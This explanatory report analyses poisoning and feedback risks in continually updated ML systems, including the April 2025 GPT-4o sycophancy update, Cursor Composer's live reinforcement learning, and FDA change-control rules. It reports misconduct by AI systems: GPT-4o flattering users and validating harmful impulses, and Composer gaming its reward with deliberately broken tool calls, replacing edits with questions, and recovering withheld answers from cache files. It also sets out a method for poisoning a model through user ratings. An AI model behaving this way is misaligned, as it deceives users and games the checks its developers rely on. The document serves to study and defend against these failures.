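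Stronger regularisation delays the attack and legitimate learning equally. In both cases the model approaches 12. If the true value had changed to 12, the data would be identical and the model would be correct.

Hu and Duan describe attacks by their budget, frequency and direction. The budget is the average squared size of the changes to a poisoned task, which is 4 in this example. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, and infrequent if that number stays below a fixed limit. The changes may push the model consistently in one direction or average out to zero.

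| Attack | Can the error be guaranteed to approach zero? |
|---|---|
| Frequent, pushing in one direction | No, even with a small budget |
| Frequent, averaging zero, with a budget that grows at least as fast as the number of tasks | No |
| Frequent, averaging zero, with a budget that grows more slowly | Yes |
| Infrequent, with any budget | Yes, with an additional check |

The negative results apply only to this family of regularised methods, so they do not rule out defences that use trusted data or other outside information.

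The additional check is for large updates, which may come from either a poisoned task or a clean task that corrects earlier poisoning. Hu and Duan therefore combine the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of everything before them. If the resulting score is unusually high, the system discards both updates.

The experiments used two image collections, each split into 100 tasks, 10 of them poisoned. The check detected every attack. On one collection, where only a single layer was trained on top of a pretrained model, the defended model stayed about as accurate as it was without an attack. But the mathematical guarantee assumes the correct relation between inputs and outputs never changes. A sudden natural change could also produce a high score, and the system would then discard the data it needed to learn from.

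### Poisoning a single task

A single poisoned task can do lasting harm. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the data for one task but has no access to the model or other tasks. The attacker applies ordinary image distortions, such as blur, and leaves the labels unchanged.

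In one experiment, a model learned ten categories of images in five tasks of two categories each. The researchers distorted all the training images for one of the two categories in the third task. The table compares this model with one that learned all the categories at once:

| Categories tested | One task at a time, clean | One task at a time, poisoned | All at once, clean | All at once, poisoned |
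|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier tasks | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| From later tasks | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The attack harmed only the poisoned task when the model learned all the tasks together, but when it learned one task at a time, it had no clean examples of earlier categories to correct the damage. The size of the effect varied with the learning method, and storing some clean old examples made the attack much less effective.

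Regularisation again involved a trade-off. Making it ten times as strong reduced the harm to later tasks by about two fifths but more than doubled the harm to earlier ones. The attacker also had to distort a large share of the task's data. Distorting 80% of the images in the chosen categories did much less damage than distorting all of them.

An ordinary validation test did not reveal the problem, because its images came from the same poisoned data. Pawlak and colleagues instead compared the model's internal responses before and after each task, using an early clean task to set the limit for a normal change. If the change was too large, the system would return to the previous model and skip the task.

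In a test where 8% of the tasks were poisoned, this method detected 80% of attacks that distorted every category and 60% of those that distorted half the categories. It classified 92.3% and 86.2% of all tasks correctly, respectively. These accuracies are unimpressive, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time. The figures imply that about half of the alarms were false in the first case and more than two thirds in the second.

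A dirty camera lens could produce the same blurred images as this attack. A rollback might be the right response to both, so a gate can sometimes act without identifying the cause. Operators still need to find the cause afterwards, because cleaning the lens will not stop an attacker.

### How closely the experiments resemble production

Artificial streams are useful because researchers know exactly when the data change. But Barboza and colleagues point out that existing generators usually create drift by arbitrarily moving the centres of groups of examples or the boundaries between classes. In real systems, a change in one variable often affects others. If a shop raises its prices, for instance, order sizes and the kind of customer may change. Barboza's team built a generator that simulates such chains of cause and effect, some of them based on relationships found in real data.

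With real streams, by contrast, researchers often don't know when or why the data changed. Korycki and Krawczyk list the type of drift as "unknown" for two of their six real streams and "mixed" for the other four. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also evaluates detectors on real streams and on artificial ones with sudden or gradual drift. To test whether a detector can identify attacks, researchers would need streams that contain both attacks and natural changes of similar size, with reliable records of which is which.

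Another difference is how quickly labels arrive. DDM can react after about a hundred examples only if it gets their labels promptly, but a hospital might wait two weeks for them.

The experiments are also small in some respects. Korycki and Krawczyk's streams had between 3 and 631 features, compared with at least 20,000 in each Instagram pipeline. Hu and Duan's 100 tasks would equal less than 17 hours of updates for a system like SONA, which releases a new version every ten minutes.

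## ChatGPT: a GPT-4o update trained on user ratings

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American. Within hours it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Microsoft had promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted its users and later produced abuse of its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked, but did not describe the vulnerability. It is therefore unclear whether the attack changed the model itself or users only found a way to make it repeat them. This makes Tay weak evidence about data poisoning, although people often cite it as an example.

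OpenAI disclosed much more about a failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' honest ratings, and nobody had attacked it.

### How OpenAI trained the update

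OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes periodic updates to GPT-4o, five of them major, in the year since the model joined ChatGPT. For each major update, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model before launch. Because ratings did not, as in online learning, adjust the live model one at a time, OpenAI had time to test the new version and have people try it.

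OpenAI started each update with a model already trained on a large body of text. It trained the model further on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored the model's answers. These signals reflected, among other things, whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users liked it. The result depended on how much weight OpenAI gave each signal.

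The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was reasonable to use, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

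Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

In addition to using thumbs ratings, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that people preferred the answers of early versions trained heavily on such signals, but that these versions showed little improvement in science or reasoning.

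### What each check found

OpenAI put the update through several checks before launch:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
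| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Flattery and agreement with mistakes | Not part of the launch process |

An A/B test gives one version of a product to some users and another to the rest, usually at random, and compares the results. Random assignment makes it likely that a difference comes from the versions rather than the users, but it does not ensure that the measured result is a good one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, won its A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

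Daily use is a doubtful measure of how much ChatGPT helps people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but even then, high usage does not show that a version is helping them.

OpenAI wrote that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

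OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. That is a fair criticism of this launch, but a vague sense that something is off would be a poor criterion for blocking updates automatically. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot estimate the testers' false alarm rate.

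A tester could have measured sycophancy directly by asking questions neutrally, asking them again with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe, and counting how often the model changed its answer. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and avoiding sycophancy was already among OpenAI's own rules for its models.

### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
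|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI quickly made a partial fix by changing the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which did not require retraining.

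The rollback restored a model that still had the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a version from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, which included GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. If performance has declined over several updates, the version before the latest one may already be faulty.

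The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in full use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases, but GG remained the default for months.

### When approval is both the reward and the test

OpenAI used user approval to help train the update and to help decide whether to release it. If users sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the change registers as an improvement in an A/B test that measures approval. The ratings could accurately record what people liked and still be a biased measure of what was good for them, whereas at Instagram the data that could reach both the training set and the holdout set was itself corrupted.

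Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this kind of training changes a model's answers. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor that depends on its reward r(y), and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β r(y))

The number β describes how strongly training pursues the reward. A simple example with invented numbers shows how approval can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose users state a false belief, and the model either agrees or corrects them. Before this stage of training, it agrees 30% of the time. The main reward signal gives a correction 0.8 and agreement 0.5. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of corrections and 80% of agreeing answers, so the rating signal is 0.6 for a correction and 0.8 for agreement. With β = 10, the outcome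 depends on the weight of the ratings:

| Weight of user ratings | Combined reward for correcting | Combined reward for agreeing | Accuracy after training | Approval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 98% | 60% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 79% | 64% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 46% | 71% |

At a weight of 50%, the combined reward still favours corrections, but by much less than before, so accuracy is 19 points lower than without the ratings. OpenAI may have meant something like this by a weakened main signal. At 80%, the model agrees with more than half of the false beliefs.

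In an A/B test between the first and last versions, the less accurate one would win. With 1,000 rated answers for each, the difference in approval would be about five times its standard error, and a larger test would only make the wrong choice look more certain. An ordinary accuracy test might also miss the problem. If only 20 of its 1,000 questions include a false belief, the fall from 98% to 46% on those questions means about ten fewer correct answers, or one percentage point overall, which a small improvement in coding or maths could offset.

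Shapira and colleagues proved that in their model, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The exponential gives very high rewards disproportionate weight, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have the higher average reward.

They also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of many questions that included a mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model agree more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement,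 and correct the user more often on the rest.

Learning from human preferences does not always make a model less truthful. The reward models in the experiment were not OpenAI's, and the proofs assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so the results explain a possible mechanism but do not show how much it contributed in April 2025. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer an answer that shares it. ChatGPT users do rate answers to their own prompts, but the conjecture is still untested.

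Their proposed remedy is to reduce the reward for agreeing with a false belief by a penalty just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the last row of the example, the penalty would be 0.10. Both kinds of answer would then have a reward of 0.64, and the model would still agree 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty requires software that recognises agreement, which is hard to detect when a user only hints at a belief. A model trained against such software may also learn to exploit its errors, a form of reward hacking discussed in the Cursor case below.

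### OpenAI's remedies and their results

OpenAI said in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let problems with deception, personality or other behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testing. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even subtle changes.

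Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results from a sycophancy test on conversations resembling real use. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early live tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same grader produced the training scores and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects, and the tests would miss the rest. The card does not make clear whether the graders were separate.

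Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that independent tests by the child safety group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it warmer, adding remarks such as "Good question". The company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from flattery. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users who preferred its warmth, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

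OpenAI has since broadened its checks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, on an October 2025 update, introduced tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The company now also publishes safety results for some smaller updates, as the list in its *Deployment safety* shows.

One such document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers an August 2026 update to ChatGPT. It has no separate section on sycophancy, but it describes long simulated conversations with difficult users. In conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. Live testing showed no increase in bad answers, and OpenAI released the update while it investigated the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable live test than to a warning from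 another check. This time, though, the live test checked for harmful answers rather than only measuring whether users were pleased. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard, so they may have exaggerated a problem that is rare in practice, although a small live test can easily miss such a problem.

The same document describes a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, has new models answer the same prompts, and checks the facts using a language model with web access. User feedback is used only to choose the test cases, not to decide which answers are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than the previous model. The method can't find errors that users didn't flag because they liked the answer, such as when the model agreed with a user's mistake.

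### Planting false content through ratings

Users can also bias ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers, as any chatbot user can. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the answer when it is false. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may learn to prefer the false statement even when it isn't asked to choose at random.

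The researchers simulated this with small open models of about 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed 200 malicious ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones. One false claim was that an invented animal was real. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included a question about the animal. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a test of overall ability would have missed the attack, just as a test of overall accuracy could miss the focused attack on SpamBayes.

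The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 malicious ratings, it still gave its usual answers about the invented animal and about false financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it produced the false content in only 16% of answers. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. After 200 malicious ratings, 60% of its programs skipped a security check on internet connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

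The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. The effect was smaller with a different training method, where the reported rates were 11% for multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% for open-ended ones.

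None of this shows that an attacker has altered a deployed system. Hillel and colleagues did not attack a commercial service, although they informed major providers of the risk. With GPT-5, they tested only the first step, and the model produced the requested false statement in 43% of trials. A provider may filter ratings, and a provider that combines ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI does, may be harder to influence. The experiments also stopped at about 10,000 ratings, far fewer than a service with hundreds of millions of users can collect.

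As with spam filters, limiting the number of ratings per account would help only a little, since 40 accounts with five ratings each could supply all 200. A provider could also exclude ratings of answers whose wording the user had dictated. That would remove the prompts in this study, although an attacker might find less obvious ways to get the same answer.

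## Cursor: a coding model updated every few hours

OpenAI had time to test its April 2025 update before launch and still released a model that flattered its users. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a much faster process in which it trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. During this training, a rule for removing bad data led the model to produce more bad data.

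### The five-hour loop

Composer is an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a programmer's request. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 from an open model, Kimi K2.5, by training it further on code and then using reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a further stage of training that uses real sessions because a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite closely but not the programmer's behavior.

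Cursor serves a version of the model and records how users respond. Software turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, which training uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. If no result is significantly worse, Cursor deploys the new version and repeats the process.

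Live training can't replace the simulations. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so the model has to be good before it can learn from its users.

Cursor reports three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Each could also have a less welcome cause:

| Measure | Change | Another possible cause |
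|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% | The model attempts fewer difficult edits |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | Disappointed users leave without replying |
| Latency, the time users wait | −10.3% | The model checks its work less |

The first alternative could easily produce a change of this size. Suppose users keep 90% of 80 routine edits and 40% of 20 risky ones, which is 80% overall. If the model stops attempting half of the risky edits, the share kept rises to 84%, even though no edit has improved. The company reported its own figures without starting values, numbers of users or margins of error, so they are modest evidence that the loop works.

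### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. They write that most other language model providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and release a new model every few months.

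Tab learns by a policy gradient, which changes the weights in the direction

average of R(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

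The formula is correct only if the actions come from the model being updated. Suppose users prefer shorter edits, and an update halves the length of the model's edits. The old data contain reactions only to the long edits. Training on the old data again would shorten the edits further, even if users already find the new ones too short. Frequent releases provide reactions to the model's current behavior, which reduces the risk of pushing a change too far.

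Tab's reward also controls when the model should suggest nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth making only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. By these figures, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

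### How a cleaning rule became an exploit

Cursor chose the zero reward in Tab on purpose, but a similar zero arose by accident in Composer and led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its designers did not intend.

Composer issues a tool call to read a file or run a command. Some calls are invalid, for example because they name a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, much as ordinary data validation would. But the model itself had produced these examples, and training could make it produce more. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

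Suppose the model succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a valid attempt is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Training therefore makes valid attempts at this task less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must sum to 1, so other actions become more likely, including broken calls, which are never penalized. A discarded example contributes nothing to the policy gradient, just like an example with a reward of 0, so the cleaning rule made a broken call worth more than a valid attempt. This arithmetic is enough to explain the broken calls, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate.

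The idealised formula from the ChatGPT case gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Assume that 1% of calls are broken at first, that β is 10, and that the success rate of valid attempts stays fixed:

| Success rate of valid attempts | Average reward | Broken calls after training, if discarded | Broken calls after training, if scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
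| 50% | 0 | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | −0.4 | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | −0.8 | 97% | 0.1% |

The rule would also hide the damage. Suppose half the tasks have a success rate of 90% and half 30%, and a broken call leaves the task undone. The success rate among the examples the filter keeps rises from 60% to 66%, even though the rate across all tasks falls from 59% to 55%. The share of discarded examples rises from 1% to 18%, so a simple alert on that share would reveal the problem.

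Live training is more exposed to this exploit than simulation. In simulation, Cursor can run many attempts at the same task and compare each with their average. If that average is −0.4, a success scores 1.4 above it and a failure 0.6 below it. These differences cancel out over all the valid attempts, so training doesn't generally discourage the model from trying. In the podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, points out that a live request produces only one attempt. If Cursor compares that attempt with the average for all tasks, even a good attempt at a hard task may score below average. Cassano declined to describe the reward, so outsiders can't tell how Cursor handles this.

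Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. With a penalty of −1, a valid attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success, but with a penalty of −0.3, the model would still score higher on average by making a broken call on tasks with a success rate below 35%. Cursor has not published the penalty it uses.

A penalty at the end of a long session may also have little effect on one bad call, because a single error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026). For that version's simulated training, Cursor added a method that targets the mistake directly. Software inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the error and records how it changes the model's probabilities. Training then moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities for that step.

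Other cleaning rules can create the same incentive. Some developers discard attempts that exceed a maximum length, which removes any penalty for being too long. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one group that found this made outputs lengthen too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from the rule in small trials and kept the overlong attempts.

### Questions in place of edits

A second exploit produced no invalid data. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. During training, it began to replace risky edits with questions.

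Some of these questions were useful, because programmers' requests are often ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions the model asked. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

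Asking a question resembles Tab's option of suggesting nothing, but an unnecessary question from Composer takes up the user's time and leaves the work undone. The reward could include a small penalty for asking. With +1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and −0.2 for a question, asking would have a higher expected reward than editing only when the edit had less than a 40% chance of being good. Cursor has not said whether its correction works this way.

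A single test could easily have pushed the model towards this fault. Cursor tests whether Composer avoids editing code when a user only asks a question, and a model that never edited anything would do well on that test. Another test covers ambiguous prompts. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines, so a model that stopped editing would do badly on CursorBench. Monitoring live use shows how often the model edits in response to users' real requests, which these tests don't measure.

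### Which exploits users notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since a flaw anywhere in how data is collected or scored can become a source of reward. But they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each exploit in effect becomes a bug report, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

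This is plausible for failures that users can see. A programmer whose request ends in a broken tool call will probably notice. But Cursor's filter discarded those examples, even though they gave users reason to complain. User dissatisfaction helps only if it is reflected in the training data or reaches someone who investigates it.

The argument also depends on how well the reward captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues write that if it truly does, raising the reward by definition improves the model. Reward hacking occurs when it does not. ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery, so their satisfaction hid the problem.

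Cheating can also be caught in simulation, without real users, if someone checks how the model earned its score. During its simulated training, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that had been removed from existing programs. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds with agentic monitoring tools.

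Users are least likely to notice exploits whose harm appears after the reward. A model might hide an error message without fixing its cause, weaken a test until faulty code passes, or leave out a security check. Suppose users keep 70% of edits that fix a bug and 85% of edits that merely hide it, because the second kind are shorter and seem to work. A reward for edits that stay in the code would then favour hiding bugs. If the consequences took three months to appear, a model updated every five hours could go through 432 versions in that time.

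Cursor has not reported exploits of this kind in live training. Finding them would require checks that don't depend on users' immediate reactions, such as security scans, expert reviews of a random sample of edits, or a count of bugs traced to the model's code months later. Only the scans would be fast enough to run before every release.

### What five hours leaves for testing

The five hours cover everything from collecting interactions to deployment, so only part of that time is available for testing. Automated test suites can run in that time, but it is too short for a month of use by volunteers, or even a day for programmers to find out whether an edit was any good.

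Cursor looks for significant regressions from the previous version, so it could miss a slow decline, as Google's comparison of successive batches can. If the share of responses that make edits fell by half a percentage point with each version, it would fall by about 17 points in a week of updates every five hours. Comparing each version with a fixed one from a month ago would reveal the decline, but testing so many versions creates a statistical problem, which the section on medical devices examines.

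One safety advantage of frequent updates is that Cursor can correct a faulty reward and release a retrained model the same day, once someone has found the fault. A slower schedule gives people more time to find it before release, but the training data is older. Cursor could send frequent versions to a small group of users to collect fresh data, and release only some of those versions to everyone after longer tests.

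### When feedback takes hours

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them only every few hours. The feedback would be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished piece of work.

If a task takes eight hours and a new version appears every five, Cursor will have replaced the model before anyone judges its work, so training on that judgement would mean using data from an older model. Cassano says Cursor is shortening the cycle for now, for stability, but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer. A longer cycle would also leave more time for testing.

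Cursor could instead keep the five-hour cycle and train only on feedback that arrives in time, but this might recreate the first exploit. A task still running at the cutoff would have no score, like a broken tool call. If failing tasks ran past the cutoff more often than successful ones, the model could learn to prolong tasks it was failing. To avoid this, Cursor would have to keep a record of each unfinished task and add the outcome later, as ByteDance does with late purchases.

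### Learning from live use elsewhere

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes another way for language models to learn from use. The method treats a user's next message as evidence of what was wrong with an answer. It compares the original answer with what the model would have said had it seen that message, much as Composer 2.5 learns from inserted hints. Models trained on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, became better at following instructions without losing other abilities. But users who give up don't write a next message, so their reasons are missing from the data.

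*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a repeated cycle in which a deployed model gathers experience, learns from it and is deployed again. The model learns from text such as error messages, because real environments rarely supply a numerical reward. Using text avoids some of the problems of designing a reward, but someone still has to decide which experiences to keep. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't show how well such a cycle works over months of commercial use.

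A security breach in autumn 2026 showed another weakness of collecting so much data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker used a key exposed by Fireworks to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few contained passwords or access keys that Cursor's redaction had missed, and the attacker used some of these to get into other systems. The attacker could not poison the records because the store was read-only, but might have been able to if the key had allowed writing.

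Cursor then moved all its live model traffic away from Fireworks, whose technology had delivered the updated weights in the real-time loop. Cursor (2026) had announced in August that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product had been renamed Grok Build. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running after these changes.

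## Medical device rules: approving a series of model updates

Cursor decides for itself when a new version of its coding model is good enough to release. A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA now lets makers get permission for a series of changes in advance. The tests between versions therefore matter more, but a model can get steadily worse even if every update passes.

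### Locked models and changing ones

The FDA historically authorised only locked models, which stay the same after release. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) points out that this gives up a key strength of machine learning, the ability to improve as more data arrive. A locked model can also become less accurate when patients or equipment change. However, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that a model that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The evidence from the original trial would then apply to an earlier version of the model than the one in use.

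Periodic retraining is a compromise between a model that never changes and one that learns continuously, if each new version is locked. The FDA uses the term "continuous learning" only for updates that software makes automatically, without human review.

### What a maker specifies in advance

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a maker intends to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

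The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It recommends the same three parts as the version of December 2024:

- a description of each planned change, including how often updates will happen and whether they are automatic
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
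- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

The 2024 text recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes. The maker sets the pass criteria in advance and tests each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. The test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different hospitals or clinics. If an update fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

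An appendix lists questions for makers to consider. Several concern problems from earlier sections, such as how the maker will stop people from manipulating the model by adding or deleting data, and whether the maker can return devices to a previous version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the monitor's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets these conditions can go straight into use. Another version turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs to make a new submission to the FDA to advertise this ability, because the plan did not include it or say how to test it.

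| Change | Is a new submission necessary? |
|---|---|
| In the plan, and made according to the protocol | No, but the maker must document it |
| In the plan, but not made according to the protocol | Probably |
| Not in the plan | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| A change to the plan itself | Generally yes |

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current version of the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding.

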